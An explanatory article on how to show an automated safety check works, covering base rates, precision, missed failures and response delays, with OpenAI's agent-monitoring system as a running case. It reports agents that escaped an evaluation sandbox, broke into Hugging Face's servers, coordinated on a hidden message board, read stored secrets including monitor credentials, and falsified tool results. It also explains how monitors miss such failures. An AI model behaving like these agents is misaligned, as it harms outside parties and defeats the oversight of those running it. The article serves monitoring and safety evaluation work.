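# How to show that an automated safety check works: detection records, base rates and histories without alarms

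## What an automated safety check does and what counts as working

An automated safety check is a procedure that examines what a system does or produces and decides whether to raise an alarm. Engineers and researchers also call it a monitor, a verifier or a detector. Aircraft have such checks, and AI developers now run them on their own models' work. A failure is an event the check is meant to catch, whether or not it does.

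OpenAI runs an automated safety check on its AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. The company outlined the system in October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, and NDTV Profit described its layers in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A language model then checks the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. For the most sensitive work, a last layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before alerting a person.

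A runtime monitor in a vehicle can be far simpler. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) gives the example of a rule that an aircraft's fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour. The deadline makes violations detectable, because an hour without pumping definitely breaks the rule. No monitor could catch a violation of the rule "the pumps will run eventually", since the pumps might still start later.

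The pump rule gives a yes or no. A language model that reads transcripts often gives something closer to a score, and someone has to choose which scores raise an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied a simple method. At each step of a language model's output, a second model estimates how likely the output is to be safe, and the check raises an alarm the first time the estimate drops below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold catches more failures but also flags more harmless output. No threshold can make up for poor estimates, however. A classifier trained for the detection task caught nearly all the harmful text in one dataset, while a safeguard model without such training caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another.

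### Four outcomes

In an invented example, an organisation runs AI agents a million times, and 100 of those runs contain a failure. A check reads every run and flags 80% of those that contain a failure and 0.1% of those that do not. Each run then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether it contains a failure and whether the check flags it.

| | A failure occurred | No failure occurred |
|---|---|---|
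| **The check raised an alarm** | True alarm: 80 | False alarm: about 1,000 |
| **The check stayed silent** | Miss: 20 | Correct silence: about 998,900 |

Recall is the share of all failures that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Medical researchers call it sensitivity, and statisticians call it power. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free cases that the check flags, here 0.1%. Specificity, another medical term, is one minus this rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. The check raised about 1,080 alarms and 80 of them were true, so its precision is about 7%. The base rate is the share of all cases in which a failure occurs, here one in 10,000. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that the check reads, here 100%.

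Recall and the false-alarm rate are properties of the check, at least while it handles the same kind of cases. Precision depends on both of these and on the base rate, which is a property of the system being checked, so the same check can have high precision on one system and very low precision on another.

The figures also depend on what counts as one case. In the example, a case is a whole run. A check that judges every turn has many chances per run to be wrong. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1% per turn and errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 turns has nearly a 10% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count a safe output as one false alarm if the check raises an alarm at any step. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret when the developer doesn't report the unit.

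### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

The expected number of alarms is

N[πr + (1−π)f]

where N is the number of cases the check reads, π the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The first term in the brackets gives the true alarms and the second gives the false ones. In the example, πr is 0.0001 × 0.8, or 0.00008, and (1−π)f is 0.9999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. Multiplied by a million, these give the 80 true alarms and the 1,000 false ones.

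Precision is the first term divided by the sum of the two. When failures are rare, π is tiny and 1−π is almost one, so a lower base rate reduces the number of true alarms but barely changes the number of false alarms. The next table applies the same check to a million runs at four base rates.

| Base rate | Failures | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
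| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Better recall raises precision only slightly. If the check caught all 100 failures in the running example, its precision would rise from 7% to 9%. If its false-alarm rate fell by 90% instead, precision would rise to 44%.

This is a reason for caution with results from test sets, where failures are usually common. In one experiment, Schirmer and colleagues applied their check to a small language model that got 74% of its mathematics problems wrong. When they allowed a false-alarm rate of around 30%, the check caught more than 90% of the wrong answers. At rates of exactly 90% and 30%, about nine in ten alarms would be true. At the same rates, the million agent runs would produce 90 true alarms and about 300,000 false ones.

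A check with low precision can still be useful if a later step sorts its alarms. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI tunes the first layer of its system to catch as many possible risks as it can and accepts the resulting false alarms. Failures are then much more common among the cases that reach the next layer. In the running example, they make up 7% of the 1,080 alarms, compared with 0.01% of the original million cases. Suppose a second check with the same recall and false-alarm rate read only those alarms, and its errors were independent of the first check's. It would pass on 64 true alarms and about one false alarm. But it would also drop 16 real failures that the first check had caught, bringing the total missed to 36.

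An organisation that watches only the number of alarms would probably not notice if its check's recall fell from 80% to 60%, even though the check would then miss twice as many failures. The expected count given by the formula would drop only from 1,080 to 1,060, and chance alone moves a count of this size by about 33 in either direction (roughly its square root).

### Three conditions for a check to work

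When people ask whether a check works, they mean more than its recall. To prevent harm, the check has to read the case and flag the failure, and someone or something has to act in time.

The first condition is that the check covers the activity in question, and this can fail however good the check is. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Spanish-language outlet Diario TI reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations on which OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. OpenAI has explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and on training runs of its frontier models, which it considered the highest-risk work. That was a reasonable way to ration monitoring, but the monitors' recall made no difference to what happened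 in the unmonitored evaluations. The company has since extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning (training by reward) run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), gives OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

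Gaps in coverage lower recall, and tests of the check do not reveal the loss. If the check in the running example read only nine runs in ten, and failures were spread evenly across all runs, it would catch 72 failures instead of 80. If the failures were concentrated in the unread tenth, it would catch far fewer.

A check can also examine the right case and fail to flag it. Rushby's fuel-pump rule comes from his discussion of an Airbus A340 on which two engines flamed out over Europe in February 2005, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks. They compared their condition, and the healthier one sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one judged healthier could not put its commands onto the aircraft's data bus, so the pumps never received its correct orders. The backup systems did not start because the computers' status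 reports indicated that at least one of them was still working. The aircraft's automated check monitored the health of the computers, but the trouble lay in the movement of the fuel, which a monitor on the pumps could have detected.

Engineers cannot always specify in advance what a check should look for. Rushby suggests that they can instead record how software behaves during testing and raise an alarm whenever its behavior in use departs from that pattern. The departure may be a real error or a situation that nobody tested. When an untested situation is more likely, he recommends logging the event rather than intervening.

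The third condition is that the alarm comes early enough to act on. A check that reads an agent's log the next morning may have full coverage and high recall and still prevent nothing. Schirmer and colleagues therefore measure detection delay, the average fraction of its steps that a model has completed when a correct alarm comes. On the mathematics problems, their simple threshold checks flagged wrong answers about halfway through. More elaborate checks caught more wrong answers but much later, so the check with the best recall may not leave the most time to intervene.

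Much depends on how people respond to an alarm when they are not sure it is real. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, and it expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security. Pausing when in doubt is the safer default, but it is demanding. If each of the 1,080 alarms in the running example took half an hour to settle, the work would take 540 hours, about 500 of them spent on false alarms. Low precision can therefore undo a check with good recall, because false alarms keep people from responding to real ones.

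In some products, the user rather than the company decides what happens after an alarm. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running agents that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Whether such a check prevents harm depends partly on the judgement of a user who may be impatient to continue.

### Safety cases and the missing entries

Checks matter more once a developer's argument for going ahead depends on them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In Rushby's account, a safety case consists of claims about which bad outcomes matter and how much risk is acceptable, evidence from tests and analyses, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claims. Safety cases took hold in Britain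 after inquiries into disasters in the petrochemical industry.

A safety case written before a system goes into use relies on predictions, and some of these turn out wrong. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose that engineers ask what could later prove each claim in the case false. For each threat, the engineers decide what to monitor, what criterion to judge it by, and what result should trigger a response. The paper's example is a self-driving vehicle whose safety case includes the claim that it detects objects reliably. The matching monitor counts missed detections across the fleet over a set period.

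AI developers have a further reason to rely on monitoring. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, and explained that it relies more heavily on monitoring and isolated environments during training because it is less certain then that a model will behave as intended. An argument that a training run is safe therefore cannot rely much on the model's good behaviour and has to rely more on the check.

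Recall is the most important quantity for such an argument, but the check's own log does not contain it. In the running example, the log holds 1,080 alarms. Staff can investigate each one, record a verdict and learn the check's precision quite well. The 20 misses are among about 999,000 cases that raised no alarm, roughly one in every 50,000, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Even the vehicle fleet can count only the missed detections that something other than the object detector has revealed. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that its own figures have the same limit, since they depend on the failures its monitors can detect. Because a miss leaves no entry, 80 confirmed alarms could mean 100 failures or many more, and an empty log could mean that the system never failed or that the check missed every failure.

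## The record of confirmed alarms

Suppose the staff in the running example have investigated all 1,080 alarms and confirmed 80 of them. Each confirmed alarm shows that the check was running at the time, could read the part of the agent's activity where the failure appeared, and detected the failure amid ordinary work. A single confirmed alarm rules out some basic faults, such as a check that someone switched off months ago or one that never receives the agent's tool calls.

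Confirmed alarms from real use also have an advantage over test results, because they involve real failures and nobody has to show that the test conditions were realistic. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson discussed a trial of intrusion detectors, programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Testers working for DARPA, the US military research agency, inserted attacks into simulated traffic on a simulated network. The detectors caught far fewer of the attacks that were new to them, but their false-alarm rates did not rise correspondingly. Axelsson suspected that this was because the harmless traffic had stayed the same between training and test.

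Confirmed alarms are evidence only about failures like the ones the check caught. Eighty alarms on agents that deleted files without permission provide little evidence about whether the check would detect an agent that lied about its results.

### Estimating precision from judged alarms

If the staff judged every alarm correctly, they know the check's precision for that period exactly (7.4%). To predict the precision of future alarms, or to estimate it from a sample, they need an interval. The Wilson interval is a common choice for proportions because it works well even with small samples. If a share p of n judged alarms is true, its limits are

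[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 80 true alarms out of 1,080, the interval runs from 6.0% to 9.1%. If the staff had judged a random sample of 200 and found 15 true alarms, it would run from 4.6% to 12.0%. In the full log, that would mean anywhere from 50 to 130 true alarms.

The sample has to be random, because busy staff tend to start with the alarms that have the highest scores or look easiest to settle, and precision among those may be quite different from precision in the whole log. Undecided alarms add uncertainty that the formula leaves out. If staff review every alarm and find 80 true, 950 false and 50 that they can't settle, precision could be anything from 7.4% to 12.0%.

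### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson drew intrusion-detection researchers' attention to the problem of low precision. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which produced a million log records and had two attempted intrusions a day. He estimated that each intrusion would leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million would contain them. This is a fifth of the base rate in the running example.

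He then calculated the share of alarms that would be true. With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, it was about 66%. Lowering recall to 70% reduced it only to about 58%. But with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it fell to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that a detector was limited mainly by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that its designers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect. By that standard, the 0.1% false-alarm rate in the running example looks much worse, because it means ten false alarms for every failure.

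By the same arithmetic, nearly every record without an alarm is harmless when intrusions are rare, whatever the detector's recall. In the running example, a broken check that never raised an alarm would be correct on 99.99% of the runs. A developer who reports only a check's overall accuracy has therefore shown almost nothing about its ability to catch failures.

Axelsson also argued, based on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, that most people would have lost faith in a detector by the time half its alarms were false. He had no experiments from computer security to support this. He also assumed his base rates and treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect. The arithmetic holds for any base rate, but his requirement of a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 applies only to a site like the one he imagined. When he compared published test results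 with that requirement, several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close to meeting it.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond to signals, because acting on every one is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless.

### False alarms from monitors of AI agents

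Monitors for AI agents have a similar problem. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false when small language models judged agents' trajectories, the records of their actions, tool calls and results. The trajectories came from two public test sets. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories, and *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains over 1,000 examples of tool use across 12 categories of risk.

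The next table gives the counts for each combination of test set and monitor. The last column gives the Wilson formula's result for those counts.

| Test set | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 56 | 30 | 53.6% | 41% to 66% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 76 | 44 | 57.9% | 47% to 68% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 269 | 122 | 45.4% | 40% to 51% |
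| TraceSafe | StepGuard (4B) | 109 | 43 | 39.4% | 31% to 49% |

In total, 239 of the 510 alarms (47%) were false. The samples are small and the intervals overlap, so the table is poor evidence that any of these monitors is more precise than another.

Yan and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the trajectory was labelled safe in the test set. Nobody reviewed alarms on agents in real use. For ATBench, a language model planned each scenario to have a safe or unsafe outcome, and automatic filters removed implausible results. Five human reviewers then audited the whole set and changed five of the safe-or-unsafe labels. Li and colleagues warn against treating the mix of trajectories as identical to the mix from deployed agents.

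The largest difference is probably the base rate, since 497 of ATBench's 1,000 trajectories are unsafe. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as a monitor on the full set. It flagged 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories, and 68.5% of its alarms were true, so it must also have flagged about 40% of the safe ones. If a monitor flagged the same shares of unsafe and safe trajectories at the base rate of the running example, about one in 4,500 of its alarms would be true. That figure is probably too pessimistic for real use, because Li and colleagues built safe trajectories from the same scenarios as unsafe ones, with the risk removed or handled correctly. Such pairs are harder to tell apart than a failure and ordinary work.

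The share of false alarms also varied between test sets. On a third set, Agent-SafetyBench, Yan and colleagues found that 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false. The false share of alarms from the 4B version of AgentDoG fell from 45% on TraceSafe to 9% on this set, and Granite Guardian's fell from 58% on ATBench to 26%. Easier cases or a higher share of unsafe trajectories could explain the drop. The range of 39.4% to 57.9% describes four combinations of monitor and test set, so a developer can't assume that it applies to a monitor in use.

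Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because true and false alarms had similar scores. Yan and colleagues checked the fifth of alarms that the monitors scored as least risky and found that 50 of the 104 were false, about as many as random picking would find. They developed a ranking method that found 65 false alarms among the same number. This helps reviewers clear false alarms sooner, but a precision estimate still needs a random sample. A team that judged only the 104 alarms picked by the ranking method and took them as typical would conclude that 63% of all alarms were false, when the real share was 47%.

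### Why the log cannot separate base rate from recall

Staff cannot work out the number of misses from the alarms, however carefully they judge each one. The expected number of true alarms is Nπr, where N is the number of runs read, π is the base rate and r is the recall. The organisation knows N, so it can estimate πr from the number of true alarms, which gives about 80 in a million. However, many pairs of values for π and r give that same product.

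| Failures in a million runs | Recall | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 20 |
| 160 | 50% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% | 80 |
| 800 | 10% | 80 | 999 | 7% | 720 |
| 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 992 | 7% | 7,920 |

In the first and third rows, the organisation would see almost the same log, although the check misses 20 failures in one and 720 in the other. From the log, the organisation can tell that at least 80 failures occurred. It can also estimate the false-alarm rate well, because almost all runs are free of failures and the rate is about 0.1% in every row. But recall could be anything up to 100%.

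A monitor with high precision can also miss most unsafe behavior. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LlamaGuard3-8B had the highest precision of all the monitors, with 85.7% of its alarms true, but it caught only 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories. ShieldAgent had a precision of only 58.0% but caught 81.4%. A manager who saw only the reviewed alarms from these two monitors would probably choose LlamaGuard3-8B, because reviewers had confirmed a larger share of its alarms.

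Changes over time are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose confirmed alarms rise from 40 one month to 80 the next, with the same amount of agent activity. Failures may have doubled from 50 to 100 while recall stayed at 80%. Or there may have been 100 failures in both months, and an update doubled the check's recall from 40% to 80%. Coverage could also have doubled, if the check read only half the runs in the first month. These explanations call for different reactions, because the agents got worse in the first case and the check improved in the other two. OpenAI's decision to extend its monitoring to more training runs and evaluations should raise its alarm count even if its models behave as before.

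The organisation can rule out some explanations by recording how many runs the check read each day and which version was in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to make robots and other physical AI systems safe, recommends that engineers interpret field evidence alongside the amount of use and the monitoring's known coverage. These records can reveal a change in coverage, but separating base rate from recall requires finding failures another way, such as by sampling runs that raised no alarm.

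### What a log entry has to contain

A list of dates marked "confirmed" would be weak evidence, since no outsider could recheck it. The same survey recommends that logs record the versions of the system and its models, the task, the relevant observations, the actions the system proposed and carried out, any interventions, the timing and the outcome. For an alarm to count as evidence about the check, its entry also needs information about the check itself and the verdict.

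| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Times of the failure, alarm and verdict | They show whether the alarm came before the harm and before anyone else knew of the problem. |
| Versions of the check and the system | An alarm raised by last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. |
| Raw input to the check | Other people can judge the case again from what the check actually read. |
| Score and threshold | They show how close the check came to missing the failure. |
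| Verdict, reasons and name of the judge | Readers can see how firm the verdict is and whether the judge had an interest in it. |
| Kind and severity of the failure | Eighty trivial failures do not show that the check catches serious ones. |
| Other safeguards that caught it, or would have | They show what the check added. |

The scores of confirmed failures can hint at what the check missed. If most were only just above the threshold, other failures probably scored just below it. If nearly all were far above it, the check detected failures of that kind by a wide margin, but it may still have given very low scores to failures of another kind.

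The entry on other safeguards is easy to neglect because it requires judging what would have happened without the check. Suppose that in 70 of the 80 confirmed cases, the agent's change would have failed an ordinary software test an hour later. The check still detected all 80 failures, but it changed the final outcome in at most ten, apart from any harm that the earlier warning prevented.

A person should record the kind of failure in the log rather than copy the check's explanation. GPT-5.4 detected most of the unsafe trajectories in ATBench, but when Li and colleagues asked it to name the kind of unsafe behaviour, its answer matched the label only 13.5% of the time. A log that relied on such explanations could make a check appear to catch kinds of failure it had never encountered.

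### Repeated causes and biased judges

Several true alarms can have the same cause. For example, one faulty tool might cause 60 agents to delete the same folder, and a check that recognises the first case will usually recognise the other 59. If the log contains 80 true alarms and the remaining 20 all had different causes, the check recognised 21 distinct problems. Each entry should therefore name the cause, so that readers can count both alarms and causes.

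Repeated alarms from the same cause also make the interval for precision too narrow, because the Wilson formula assumes that alarms are independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of alarms by 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of alarms per cause and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within a cause are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If the 1,080 alarms came in groups of ten and ρ were 0.5, they would carry about as much information as 196 independent alarms, and the interval would be roughly as wide as the one from the sample of 200. The 4,054 alarms on Agent-SafetyBench have this problem, since they come from 1,400 test cases, with three trajectories per case and two monitors. Yan and colleagues resampled whole cases rather than single alarms to estimate the uncertainty in their ranking results.

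A repeated cause of false alarms can also distort precision. If a harmless nightly backup set off 600 of the 1,000 false alarms, exempting it would raise precision from 7% to 17%. The check would be no better at detecting failures, and it would miss any that happened during the backup.

The people who judge the alarms also make mistakes, so the base-rate problem applies to their verdicts too. Suppose they reach the right verdict 95% of the time, on true and false alarms alike. They would confirm about 76 of the 80 true alarms and about 50 of the 1,000 false ones, so about 40% of the 126 "confirmed" alarms in the log would be false.

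Mistakes become more likely when reviewers know what the check decided. A reviewer who reads the check's explanation first may look for details that support it, while one who has dismissed 50 alarms that morning may dismiss the next too quickly. An organisation can reduce both effects by hiding the score and explanation, mixing in some cases that the check did not flag, and having two people judge each case separately. This takes more time, so it may be practical only for a random sample of the alarms.

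How often two such judges agree is also useful evidence. The ATBench audit changed only five of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, but it was correcting existing labels, so this is weaker support than the same agreement between people who had judged independently. In a separate study, Li and colleagues found that human annotators agreed on the kind of unsafe behaviour only 67.3% of the time. A log's count of each kind of failure may therefore be much less reliable than its total.

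## What happened after the alarm

An organisation can confirm every alarm in its log and still suffer harm from every failure. In the running example, the check flags 80 of the 100 failures. Suppose that each failure causes harm unless someone stops it, and that staff recognise 70 of the 80 alarms as real, decide to act on 60 of those and finish in time for 45. The check's recall is 80%, but the organisation stops only 45% of the failures. If a better check flagged 90 failures and staff handled its alarms the same way, they would stop about 51. If they handled all the existing alarms correctly and in time, they would stop 80.

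An alarm, a review, a decision and an action come between a failure and its outcome, and any of these can go wrong while the others work. The response to each alarm is therefore evidence in its own right.

### Measuring the delays

To find the slow step, an organisation needs to record four delays for each true alarm.

| Delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The failure begins | The check raises an alarm |
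| Pick-up | The check raises an alarm | A person starts to review it |
| Decision | The review starts | Staff decide to act or to dismiss the alarm |
| Containment | Staff decide to act | The activity has actually stopped |

An incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026 shows why a single "response time" can mislead. During a training run, an agent contacted a public chatbot from an environment that should have prevented this. *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (Mediafax, Romania) reported that the monitoring system detected the contact after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. *מודל פרץ מגבלות* (Arutz Sheva, Israel), citing Fortune, reported that an automatic mechanism for stopping the run had failed, so engineers had to stop it by hand. More than two hours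 of the delay therefore came after the review had started.

Reviewers can also misread a correct alarm. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found cases in which an agent's requests had gone out, but its failure to get the information it was looking for had been taken as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside world.

An organisation should report its slowest response times as well as the median, and it should include alarms that are still unsettled. Leaving out the unsettled alarms makes the average response look too fast, because they are often the ones that have waited longest.

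### When an alarm reduces harm

Let D be the sum of the four delays and H the time a failure takes to cause harm if nobody intervenes. An alarm can prevent the harm only if D is less than H. When an agent deletes a folder, H may be less than a second, and only an automatic block is fast enough. When an agent gathers passwords over several days, a person has time to act.

Even a timely response may have made no difference. The log should show that the failure was still in progress when staff acted, that their action ended it, and that it did not resume by another route. There should also be some reason to think that no other safeguard would have stopped it.

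OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which detection led to action. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more control. To show that these changes reduced harm, OpenAI would have to compare failure rates before and after them, with the same monitoring applied to both periods.

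### The Hugging Face incident as a detection record

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 left an unusually detailed public record of alerts and responses. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an internal research model, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet. The next table follows the account in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), with times in UTC.

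| Date | Signal | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | None that OpenAI describes | The activity continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open network connections. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the run need not be stopped. | The activity continued. |
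| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after a shared software service had crashed. | Responders took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked some routes. | Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. |
| 11–13 July | None that OpenAI describes | None | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. | Neither company yet knew the source. |
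| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity. | Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. | Agents had meanwhile gone deeper into OpenAI's systems. |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, blocked the evaluation and removed accounts that the agents had created. | The companies connected the two incidents, and containment began. |

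All three automated alerts were correct, but OpenAI chose which alerts to describe after it knew how events had turned out, so they are weaker evidence of the tools' precision than they seem. A full record would include the false alarms from the same weeks, which might also help explain why staff did not treat the June alert as more serious.

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and responders correctly traced its cause. The check and the review both worked, so the failure was in deciding how to respond. Stopping that run might have achieved little by itself, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs launched on or after 7 July. Treating the message board as a serious incident might have achieved more. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had found it in June, yet OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for detection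 and response still did not know it existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. A log of responses should therefore record who learned of each finding and what they decided.

The 5 July alert came about nine days after agents had gained administrator access to the service, and it led to only a partial fix. After responders rebuilt the service, three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed, which suggests that the fixes closed some routes. About 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the internet by another route.

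The alert on 19 July came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, too late to prevent it. A separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert, which was useful mainly because the investigation led responders to the Hugging Face credentials. The first runs stopped five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors.

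OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, concluded that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, put more of the blame on monitoring systems that failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Her explanation fits the break-in, for which OpenAI reports no alarm, but it fits 27 June less well, because staff received an alert that day and investigated it.

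The lack of misalignment monitoring on these evaluations helps explain the missing alarms. OpenAI's technical report states that the monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding use of its frontier models rather than on research workloads. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had also named frontier training runs as a target. All the alerts in the table came from tools that monitored networks, accounts and services, which may detect a problem only when it disturbs the infrastructure. OpenAI says its present monitors would have caught the activity earlier, but that claim is hypothetical and adds nothing to the record of what happened.

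Hugging Face also had trouble responding to alarms. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the signals' priority was never raised as it should have been, and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted analysis with connecting the signals that revealed the compromise. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

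The day of the week may affect how quickly people respond to an alarm. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and OpenAI's three alerts and the incident on 20 September also fell on weekends. The alert of 19 July came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It is unclear whether staffing contributed to any of the delays, but a record of responses on weekday afternoons would be poor evidence of how people respond on weekends or in the early morning.

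### What outside investigators could establish

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. To test whether their data was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the agents in their roughly 1,300 transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

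This is strong evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but not about the response. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The earlier events in training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems were also out of scope. The account of who received each alert at OpenAI, and why they acted as they did, therefore comes only from OpenAI.

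The investigators also had doubts about their own evidence. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents under investigation had falsified. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two accounts may describe different logs, but the disagreement matters for any detection record, because a reviewer who reads a falsified transcript can dismiss a true alarm in good faith.

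### Ignored alarms in medicine

The on-call staff on 27 June looked into a correct alert and let the run continue. Medical researchers have long studied similar decisions by doctors, whose prescribing software warns them about allergies, dangerous drug combinations and other risks. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

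An override may be the right decision, so a high override rate does not prove that clinicians are careless. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 prescribing alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of patients' charts and judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for alerts about allergies. An organisation that tracked only the total override rate would not know that overrides of kidney alerts were a particular concern.

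Frequent false alarms may also slow people's responses, which would fit Axelsson's argument that operators lose faith in a detector. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses and reviewed about 5,000 alarms from bedside monitors. No action was required for 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more such alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busier shifts could explain part of the difference.

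Making an alarm harder to ignore can create new risks. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to usual practice or to an alert that nearly blocked a risky combination of a blood thinner and an antibiotic (*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, 2010). Clinicians who received the alert dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed, a harm they would have missed if they had measured only compliance with the alert.

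### How a response hides the outcome

An effective response to an alarm makes the check harder to evaluate. If staff stop the agent, nobody learns whether it would have caused serious harm or corrected its own mistake.

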